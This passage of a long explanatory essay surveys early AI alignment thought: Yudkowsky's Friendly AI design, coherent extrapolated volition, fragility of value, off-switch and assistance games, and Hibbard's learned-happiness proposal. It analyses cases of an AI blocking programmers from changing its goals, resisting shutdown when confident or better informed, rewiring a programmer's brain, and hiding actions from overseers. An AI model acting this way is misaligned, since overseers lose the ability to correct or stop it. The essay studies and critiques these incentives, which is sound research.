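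Simple counting explains the refusal in the first dialogue. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and regards them all as correct by definition. The programmers want to remove G3. The AI predicts that if it blocks them, its future self will pursue all three goals, and that if it lets them go ahead, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2. The first future fulfils all three of its current goals and the second only two, so the AI blocks the programmers.

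The same AI would give up a subgoal without resisting. If it was pursuing the subgoal only because it expected that to lead to G1, it has no reason to continue once it learns otherwise. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept changes to its supergoals just as readily. *What is Friendly AI?* warns that programmers can't wait until the AI is powerful to make its goals uncertain, because an AI with absolute goals will also resist that change.

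An example with invented numbers, which does not come from Yudkowsky's book, shows what doubt changes. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that its makers really intended G3. Pursuing G3 is worth +1 if they did and −1 if they did not, and dropping it is worth 0. If the AI blocks the programmers and pursues G3, it can expect

*0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2*

If it lets the programmers decide, they will make the wrong decision at some rate *e*. The AI gains 1 when G3 was intended and they rightly keep it, and loses 1 when it was not intended and they keep it by mistake. It can expect

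*0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e*

The AI therefore does better by allowing the correction if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if it gives G3 a probability *p* of at least one half, it will allow correction when *e* is below 1 − *p*. At a probability of 0.95, it will allow correction only if the programmers are wrong less than one time in twenty. If it is certain of G3, blocking yields 1 and allowing yields 1 − *e*, so it blocks for any *e* above 0.

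The AI gives way because it expects that doing so will serve its own goals better, so the calculation doesn't require it to be humble or obedient. But the result depends on how confident the AI is, even if that confidence is unjustified. An AI that is wrongly 99 per cent sure of G3 will block programmers who are mistaken only 2 per cent of the time.

### What the AI has to be uncertain about

Attaching a probability to each goal isn't enough. Yudkowsky warned that if certain signals move the probabilities up and down, and nothing else gives them meaning, the AI will come to want the signals, as in the second dialogue. The numbers would then measure how strongly the AI wants something, even if they were called probabilities.

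Yudkowsky called the remedy external reference semantics. The AI thinks of Friendliness as something outside its own mind that it can be wrong about. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of a programmer who types that the sky is blue. A simple program stores this as a fact. A true mind would treat it as evidence from somebody who has probably seen the sky. If the programmer wrote the next day that the sky is purple at night, the mind would change its view, because the programmer's word was its only reason for believing the sky was blue. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat statements about its goals in the same way.

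He compared three ways the AI might represent its goal. If its aim is "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains", it can replace the contents with something easier to achieve. If its aim is a fixed list, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes, it will not cheat this way, but it will defend the list against improvements as well as damage. If its aim is what the list approximates, it gains nothing by tampering with the list and has a reason to welcome improvements.

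The book calculates how a programmer's comment changes an AI's confidence that an action is Friendly. The AI starts 90 per cent sure. It expects the programmer to approve a Friendly action 80 per cent of the time and condemn one only once in ten thousand cases. It expects him to condemn an unFriendly action 90 per cent of the time and approve one by mistake 1 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, he says nothing. If he approves the action, the AI's confidence rises to 99.86 per cent. If he condemns it, the AI's confidence drops to about 0.1 per cent. If he says nothing, its confidence rises from 90 to 95.24 per cent, because he is more likely to comment on an unFriendly action than on a Friendly one.

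The remaining doubt also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If an outcome has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the outcome has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Usually the doubt about the description doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it affects every option equally. But it does matter when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers. The AI may not know what the description has left out, but it can see that it is less likely to achieve it if the programmers can no longer tell it what is missing.

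All of this depends on the AI trusting its programmers, and at first it trusts them because they told it to. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity but saw that it limits how much the AI can trust them. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2 per cent chance that self-serving bias has corrupted everything its programmers say. It can't then trust them more than 99.8 per cent on their word alone, because biased people would also call themselves trustworthy. Honest mistakes would do limited damage, but a deliberate lie about something basic could discredit nearly everything they had taught it. Yudkowsky gave this as an example of what he called a philosophical crisis.

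### From the programmers' words to humanity

An AI that only collected its programmers' moral verdicts would have little guidance when they were wrong or absent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to learn the causes of those verdicts, which he called "shapers". They range from a belief in equality to a dislike of arbitrary exceptions. For example, most people would immediately reject a proposal to count a request for half as much if it comes from a person whose surname ends in "p", because they can't see why the letter matters. An AI that had learned to look for a reason could reject the proposal without a special ruling about surnames. It could also correct its programmers. If one of them reached a moral conclusion from a good principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, replace the belief and draw a better conclusion.

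People can't always give their reasons, so Yudkowsky added "anchors". An anchor marks a judgement whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, as when a programmer feels that something is wrong but isn't sure why. If the programmer's argument for the judgement turns out to be bad, the AI keeps the judgement, suspects that there is a better reason, and looks for it. The whole arrangement is called shaper/anchor semantics.

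Causal validity semantics applies the same thinking to the AI's own code and goals. The AI sees them as the result of a chain of causes that began with what its makers intended, and it tries to repair accidents along the way. A person who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen recognises the "q" as a mistake. Similarly, an AI that finds that stray radiation has altered one of its goals has no reason to adopt the new one. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would also rewrite its basic design if its makers realised they had designed it badly, and even give up causal validity semantics if they came to regret using it.

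Yudkowsky relied on a rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. But he saw that tracing the causes back leads past the programmers to self-replicating chemicals, which had no valid purposes to pass on. He thought the rule would have to stop applying at some point, since it would otherwise eliminate every reason for following it, but he admitted he was still unsure about this part.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to end up with the same values whichever competent team had built it. He divided each person into three layers. The lowest, "panhuman" layer consists of the evolved traits that nearly everyone shares. The middle layer contains abilities and emotional strengths, which vary along a bell curve, and the top layer contains personal beliefs and memories. He thought Friendliness should rest on the two lower layers, without anything from the programmer's personality. He imagined laying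 everyone's preferences on top of one another, so that selfish wishes would spread out thinly, since each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. He gave the example of two children with a candy bar, where the boy wants all of it and the girl wants them to have half each. Giving the boy three-quarters would not be a fair compromise. Likewise, if 95 per cent of people think equal shares of the solar system are fair and the remaining 5 per cent each want all of it, that 5 per cent doesn't change the result.

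This is the least convincing part of the design. Some shared feelings, such as loyalty to one's own group, are neither selfish nor altruistic. That loyalty is found nearly everywhere, and it will not cancel out if some groups are much larger than others. As a fallback, Yudkowsky asked only for enough agreement to settle the worst cases. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity for the sake of the Riemann Hypothesis. That guess seems safe, but people would still disagree about much of what a powerful AI ought to do.

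### Why Yudkowsky called the book obsolete

Yudkowsky called his main conclusion recent and very tentative, and wrote that he would not be surprised if it needed correction. He later told readers on his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread from about ten years after the book, one commenter says Yudkowsky insists the book is obsolete, and agrees with him. Another explains that coherent extrapolated volition has largely replaced it, and a third says it lacks the mathematical rigour that the Institute seemed to want by then. The book still had admirers in the thread, and one commenter knew of people at the Institute who thought it made points found nowhere else.

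*What is Friendly AI?* had estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. By his 2004 proposal, three years later, Yudkowsky thought it was hard even to design a framework that would not automatically wipe out the human species. He had also replaced his account of what the AI should aim at. In his new example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but in a sense he wants B, and the AI should extrapolate this second kind of wanting for everyone. The AI would no longer settle things by majority vote, since a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

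The new proposal kept the behavior that saves the Midwest in the fourth dialogue. When a young AI finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

### The same idea as mathematics

The idea that an AI would defer to people because it is unsure of its goals had no mathematical form in 2001. Researchers at Berkeley later gave it one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The robot does best by working this out from what the person does. Researchers now call such set-ups assistance games. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, generalised the approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's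 only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from human behaviour.

The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) deals with correction. A robot is considering an action that is worth an unknown amount *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, these options are worth

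*act: E[U]; switch off: 0; wait: E[max(U, 0)]*

where *E* means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is never worse than either alternative, because the person lets the good actions through and stops the bad ones. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way. With the numbers used earlier for G3, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own doubt against the person's unreliability.

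An assistance game also avoids the trap in the second dialogue. The person's values are fixed at the start, so the robot can't raise its score by changing the person's mind. This simplifies the mathematics, but real people's preferences change, and a machine may influence them. The games also cover less than the 2001 design. They begin with a list of things the person might value and a probability for each, whereas Yudkowsky wanted his AI to consider that its whole way of thinking about goals might be wrong.

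### What happens when the machine has learned enough

Yudkowsky himself became one of the critics. In an Arbital article on what he called the problem of fully updated deference, he argued that an AI with doubts about its goal would do better to learn what people know by observing them than to let them correct it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer and can pursue the goal directly. In the G3 example, the probability rises towards 1 and the error rate the AI will tolerate falls towards 0.

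If the AI has learned the right goal, there may be nothing wrong with this. A driverless car full of small children shouldn't stop on the motorway just because one of them has pressed a button. In 2001, Yudkowsky looked forward to a time when AI would no longer defer to people. He wanted a young AI never to hide its thoughts from its programmers, but he could imagine wanting a far more intelligent one to hide its actions from him.

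The danger is that the AI will become confident about the wrong goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives small examples in which a programming error in the robot's list of possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true goal isn't on the list, more evidence can only make the robot surer of a wrong one, and it may then dismiss the command as a human mistake. Uncertainty therefore protects people against mistakes the designers allowed for, but perhaps not against others. Causal validity semantics was supposed to cover those others too, but Yudkowsky described it only in words.

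*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) found another limit. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. Without this assumption, an assistant may see that an action is useful when the person can't, so deferring to the person would lose the benefit. Even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goals will then sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the assistant defer less. This is awkward for the 2001 proposal, because a superintelligence would nearly always know things that its programmers did not.

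Assistance games have become more practical. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what they were building. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, and the assistant had to infer the right one from what its partner did. Human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list, but the building task doesn't test whether the assistant would let people stop it.

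Other researchers no longer rely on doubt to make a machine defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above the machine's task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. This kind of deference need not fade as the machine learns. But it resembles a design that Yudkowsky rejected in 2001, in which letting the programmers make changes is a goal in its own right. He thought such a goal would be prone to failure. His example was the AI in his second dialogue, which accepts every correction and then sets about rewiring the programmer's brain.

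## The case that a stated goal leaves out most of what is wanted

Between 2004 and 2011, Yudkowsky argued that any order, law or list of principles short enough to write down would leave out most of what people care about. He thought a powerful machine given such an instruction would sacrifice the things it omitted to get slightly more of what it specified. If he was right, designers can't simply tell a machine what they want, so they have more need of one that defers to them.

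### A wish in a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a wheelchair user whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The user can't go in after her but owns an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome happens. The Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English. The user operates it by giving each outcome a probability of a reset, which changes the odds between any two outcomes A and B:

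*new odds of A to B = old odds × (1 − reset probability of A) / (1 − reset probability of B)*

If a tossed coin has a 99 per cent chance of a reset when it lands heads and a 1 per cent chance when it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

The user shows the Pump a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets any future in which the user presses it. But pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, and a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

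If the user adds a clause against explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish might also rule out the walls crumbling until the building has no outside, or a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky compared adding clauses to programming a calculator by typing in the answer to one sum after another. People avoid blowing up a building with their mother in it because they foresee that she would die and don't want her to, not because their brains contain a rule against it. Each new clause copies one such judgement into the wish, which would eventually have to contain a judgement on every possible course of events.

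Asking for the mother's survival would be better than asking for her distance from the building, but the user wants more for her than survival. She might live with terrible burns, or come out unhurt but traumatised by the giant purple monster that carried her. Most people would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. A genie that shared all of the user's standards would be safe, but the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

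The explosion is less inevitable than the story suggests. Yudkowsky also describes connecting the Pump to a machine that dispenses money, with settings that make $100 ten times as likely as $10 to escape a reset. Suppose the user treats distance the same way, and an ordinary rescue was originally a thousand times likelier than an explosion. If the explosion throws the mother ten times as far, its odds rise tenfold, and a rescue is still a hundred times likelier. The disaster requires a setting that favors distance more strongly, or a wish that would hardly ever come true through ordinary events. But people mostly want powerful machines for wishes of that second kind.

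In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note objecting to people who cited the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the Pump in the essay isn't an AI. The essay is about how much a machine's goals would have to contain, so a language model's grasp of human values doesn't refute it.

### Complicated and fragile

Yudkowsky measured the content of those goals by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A million sevens have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because the shortest program that prints them is almost always about as long as the digits themselves. All the judgements a person would make have finite complexity, since brains are finite, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it was small.

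The LessWrong entry *complexity of value* supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. People often pursue several at once, but they don't seem to want one merely as a means to another. The entry claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code. It concedes that nobody can be certain of this without a settled theory of what makes anything valuable, because such a theory might turn out to be simple. Its evidence is that the list has more than one item and that many items seem to have no short definition.

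*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the stronger claim that human value is fragile as well as complex. Yudkowsky argued that losing any one of several parts of it would leave the future worth almost nothing. A mind with every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, might feel that it had helped a friend without having any friends. A machine with no consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this was possible.

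Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most harm. But he added that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a good future needs a detailed inheritance from human morality. If three human values are enough to make an alien worth befriending, people could lose many of the others without losing everything of value. Yudkowsky could reply that each of the three is itself complicated, since human boredom, for example, applies to some repeated activities but not to breathing.

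The argument from these essays runs roughly as follows:

1. What people value is complicated, and no short description captures it.
2. It is also fragile, because it has several parts whose loss would, on its own, make an outcome nearly worthless.
3. A powerful machine will find ways to achieve its goal that its makers never considered, and will choose among them by that goal alone.
4. The ways that score highest will usually sacrifice things the goal leaves out.
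5. Therefore a powerful machine with a short stated goal will probably bring about an outcome that is nearly worthless.

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), the short conference version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, describes Friendly AI as solvable, though not by any simple design. It recommends that a machine learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

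### What happens to the things a goal omits

The wish story supports the fourth premise only by example. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Stuart Russell explained why a machine often won't leave alone the things its goal doesn't mention. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may find the result highly undesirable. The variables usually compete for the same resources, so the system will sacrifice whatever the goal omits for even the smallest gain, as with the solar system.

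Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of a world with limited resources, and gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. They worked out the conditions under which endlessly optimising any such goal makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. They also found that the person does better if the goal can refer to the whole state of the world, or if the person can keep revising the goal while the machine works.

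An invented example, not taken from any of these authors, shows how the damage can stay hidden at first. A machine divides ten units of a resource between *x*, which its goal mentions, and *y*, which its goal omits. The true value of the result is the square root of *xy*. The last column shows what the true value would be if it were *x* + *y* instead.

| *x* (in the goal) | *y* (left out) | True value if √(*xy*) | True value if *x* + *y* |
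|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Until *x* reaches 5, the machine's score and the true value rise together, so anyone who stopped checking there would think the goal was good. At 8, people are no worse off than they were when *x* was 2. At 9, the true value is still 3, but the last unit of *x* reduces it to zero.

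True value collapses because nothing can replace *y*. If *x* is a perfect substitute for *y*, as in the last column, people lose nothing when *y* disappears. In an intermediate case, where true value is √*x* + √*y*, an even split is worth about 4.5 and putting everything into *x* is worth about 3.2, so the machine's choice leaves people with just under a third less than they could have had.

The complexity of human values therefore doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. In 2004, Yudkowsky criticised people who hoped to give an AI ten great moral principles. He represented human motivation as a sum, *U1* + *U2* + *U3* + ..., and asked what would happen to components 11 to 245 if a machine had rough copies of only the first ten. With a sum, people keep whatever the ten components provide, so the outcome is worthless only if the missing ones can fall far enough below zero to cancel it. By 2009,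 Yudkowsky was describing something more like a product, in which a zero in any component makes the total zero. The argument for catastrophe depends on either large negative values or something like a product, and the length of Frankena's list is not evidence for either.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser appears twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no urge to rebel. It might also want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system. The machine turns first the whole earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

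In Bostrom's paperclip example, the designers were supposed to build in philanthropy and failed. People often retell it as a story about a factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets far too many, but Bostrom doesn't mention an owner or an order. The example is meant to show that a very intelligent machine can have a worthless goal even when its makers have good intentions. It isn't evidence that this is likely.

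Bostrom also described a subtler failure, which he called a false utopia, in which a superintelligence creates a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. This is closer to the endlessly repeated experience in *Value is Fragile* than to a planet of paperclips, and the designers might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

### Philosophical and technical failure

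Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguishes two kinds of mistake that well-meaning programmers can make. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but doesn't do what the programmers think it does, as when a machine trained to value human smiles fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. In a philosophical failure, the machine pursues the goal its makers chose, but the goal was bad.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism. In the late nineteenth century, many honest and intelligent people supported communism because they expected it to make workers happier and richer and to shorten their hours. They had not yet seen what happened in the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky argued that a programmer who builds a favourite political system into an AI, whether communism or libertarianism, risks making this kind of mistake permanent.

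People who support communism believe it will have certain effects and judge that those effects would be good. A capable AI could correct the belief. If Charles Babbage had built an intelligent machine before Copernicus was born, it could have stopped believing that the Sun circles the Earth, provided that its makers had taught it to reason from evidence. But an AI with communism as its supergoal has been given only the conclusion, without the belief and judgement behind it. It may discover that communism makes workers poorer and have no reason to stop, because its goal doesn't include their welfare.

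The programmer has specified a means where an end was needed, as in the factory where painting cars green had become a supergoal. Yudkowsky compared the problem to writing a chess program that plays better than its author. If the author supplied the moves, the program would play no better than the author, so the author has to specify what counts as winning and let the program search for moves.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. The owner of the Outcome Pump got exactly the distance they specified, which looks like a philosophical failure, but they also expected the setting to produce a rescue, which looks like a technical one. Yudkowsky called the communist AI a philosophical failure but blamed it on a lack of technical knowledge.

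Programming ends instead of means isn't enough, because somebody still has to state the ends. "Happy workers with short hours and plenty to eat" would be a better goal than "communism", but it is nearly as short, and the argument from fragility applies to it too.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky answered that the programmers shouldn't try to state the ends. A year earlier, Bostrom had suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to base the machine's goal on a question of this kind, asked about all of humanity.

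In this theory, a person's volition is what they want in the sense that Fred wants the box with the diamond, even though he asks for the other one. To extrapolate it, the AI would model Fred's mind and predict how his wishes would change if he knew more and thought faster. Suppose Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If another week of thought would lead him to prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear, his volition favours the simple method.

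The AI would also ask what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished he were. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he would be horrified by his decision once his hatred had faded, the AI shouldn't count the decision as part of his volition. Finally, the AI would predict how people would change one another if they had "grown up farther together", since people don't form their values in isolation.

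Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such predictions. An extrapolated wish has spread if nobody can predict it well, for example if Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It has muddle if it contradicts itself, for example if Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. The wish's distance is how hard it would be to explain to the present Fred.

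Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have.

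Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He left both the rules and the correction in the paper. He saw coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic", a process for finding out what humanity would want to run in its place. The replacement might be a constitution or another AI. If humanity's extrapolated volition was that nobody should act on extrapolated volitions, the system would shut itself down.

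### Whose wishes count, and would they agree?

In answer to the objection that programmers could extrapolate only their own friends or country, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen, so they look for advice both sides could accept. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation because they couldn't persuade him to include only Islam. Yudkowsky intended to follow the same advice.

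Even "the whole world" leaves open who counts. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of people now alive and letting them decide whether to include chimpanzees. People who care about chimpanzees would bring that concern to the decision, but the chimpanzees would have no say. He saw a similar difficulty with infants. An AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's volition might find no wish to grow into a human adult, and he thought other people's wishes should then carry some weight.

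Yudkowsky took more seriously the possibility that most people are not very kind, even after extrapolation. If only 20 per cent are, the other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to put themselves in hell, but they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or exclude the kind minority altogether. He called this "a real possibility". Christian Rovner, a questioner, was uncomfortable with it because he thought some rights should hold whatever the majority wants. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

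Rovner leaned towards a libertarian design that would never let one person's volition override another's. Yudkowsky objected that a collective process could decide to give everyone separate rules, but a process that started with separate rules could not switch to a collective one. This is a good reason to start with the collective process if people can survive its mistakes, but a minority that it excluded might not get the chance to correct it.

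He proposed one more safeguard, a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the process off but not steer it. If the process failed, they might try another definition of volition, up to about three times. He calculated that this would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the amount of information in a choice among three options.

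Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain things that would horrify people today, as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. The Last Judge would have to tell this horror from the horror of a real catastrophe, using only present-day values. If the Judge got it wrong, the extrapolation could fail in the case it was designed for, where people today are mistaken about morality. Yudkowsky admitted that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely, and he wasn't sure that his theory would require one.

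People's wishes might also fail to converge. Yudkowsky replied by extending his 2001 point about selfish and altruistic wishes to hatred and love. He argued that the hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians pull in opposite directions, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. If people would still disagree when they knew more, he wanted the AI to report that humanity doesn't want anything coherent rather than force an answer.

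This reply supports convergence on a few urgent matters better than convergence in general. More thought can also create disagreement, if people agree now only because neither side has examined its principles. Yudkowsky allowed for this to some extent. He thought the process might offer only "emergency first aid" and leave most of the future to people's own decisions, in which case a rough prediction might be enough. He also worried that a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and he didn't know whether avoiding such models would bias the results.

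Even if people agreed on what matters, they would still have to decide how to trade one good thing against another. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley cites several impossibility theorems that ethicists have proved about objectives that people must pursue together but can't reduce to one another. He concludes that an advanced AI should not have a utility function. That is a problem for any design that extrapolates humanity's wishes and gives the machine the result as a single quantity to maximise.

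### Are human values simpler, sturdier or easier to learn than this?

A hedonist can deny the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument by holding that everything on Frankena's list matters only for the pleasure it gives. Yudkowsky's example of the mind that feels it has helped a friend is meant to show that people want more than the feeling. The hedonist may reply that people are wrong about this and would change their minds if they thought about it long enough. Extrapolation could then produce a simple goal. Yudkowsky's examples make this seem unlikely but can't rule it out.

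The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that values are complex but denies that they must lead to a complex future. Someone with elaborate tastes in food might still order the same dish every night. If this is right, a monotonous future isn't proof that something has gone wrong. But the programmer's work wouldn't be much easier, because the machine would still need the complex values to determine which simple future is right.

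Other critics think value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claimed. A cosmopolitan might say that minds with quite different values could still have worthwhile lives, and that insisting on human values is bigoted. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But he argues that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't share.

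Yudkowsky also argued that an intelligent machine would not necessarily develop something like boredom. A machine that never tries anything new will miss better ways of reaching its goals, but he thought it would explore only as long as this helped it reach them. A gambler who wants only money might try every slot machine in a casino, then play the best one for ever. People want novelty for its own sake, which he regarded as an accident of how they evolved. His argument is convincing if the best option stays the same, but a machine in a changing world would have to keep exploring.

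All of his examples remove a value completely, but a slight error may be much less harmful. Suppose true value is √(*xy*), and a machine's goal includes both *x* and *y* but gives *x* too much weight, so that it maximises *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4. It will choose 6 units of *x* and 4 of *y*, which gives a true value of about 4.9, only 2 per cent below the maximum of 5. But an error about what counts as *y* could be as bad as leaving *y* out. If the machine counts the feeling of friendship as friendship, it may produce a great deal of what it measures as *y* while the true *y* falls to zero.

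Finally, a value can be easy to learn even if it is hard to write down, just as nearly everyone can recognise a chair though few could define one precisely. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* recommends learning, but a learning machine needs a target. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the standard concept of preference is inadequate. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward to expect from a situation. If we do lack a good definition, a machine could learn its target very accurately and still not learn what people value.

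## The case for learning goals from human reactions, and the smiley-face objection

If nobody can write human values down, a machine might still learn them by watching people. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in a 2001 magazine column. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter used the proposal as its example of a technical failure rather than a philosophical one, and the two argued about it by email in June 2006. Their argument still matters because companies now train AI systems on learned predictions of human approval.

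### Machines that love people

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted intelligent machines to love all humans, meaning that they would want humans to be happy and prosper. He thought Asimov's laws could not achieve this, because every law is ambiguous and somebody has to judge how it applies. He worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" searching the laws for loopholes. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he added that there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own laws, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm human judges. He compared such laws to expert systems, programs that follow fixed written rules, which had failed to produce intelligent behaviour.

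His alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. Animals do this with built-in values such as eating and avoiding pain. Engineers could choose different values for a machine, and Hibbard described how:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers build what these machines have learned into more intelligent machines, as fixed values that reward them when people are happy and penalise them when people are unhappy.
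3. The intelligent machines learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions also count as values.

Hibbard saw that the details could go wrong. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1 out of 10. The average is 5, and a machine that maximises the average could raise it to 7 by killing the third person. In 2001 he suggested that the machine should instead be like a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to those who need it. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he added that the machine might keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible value. If that value were 0, killing the third person would lower the average to about 4.7.

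Hibbard also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest. They would acquire some anyway, such as a desire for more accurate simulations, but he considered these safe because they would serve human interests. In the terms used earlier, they would be subgoals of human happiness. But a subgoal is safe only if its supergoal is, so his plan depends on the machine recognising happiness correctly.

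Hibbard expected the greater difficulty to be political, because corporations would want machines that valued profit and governments would want machines that valued military power. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives.

### How a drawing could count as a smile

Yudkowsky asked whether a machine trained to recognise smiling people might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. His *Magical Categories* (2008) explains the reasoning in more detail.

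Many different rules can fit the same set of labelled examples. There are 16 possible images of four pixels, each black or white, and 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules for dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 64 rules still agree with every label, and half of those count any given unlabelled image as a smile. Yudkowsky's example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. Each label halves the number of rules that still fit, but any realistic training set would leave an astronomical number. Which one the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

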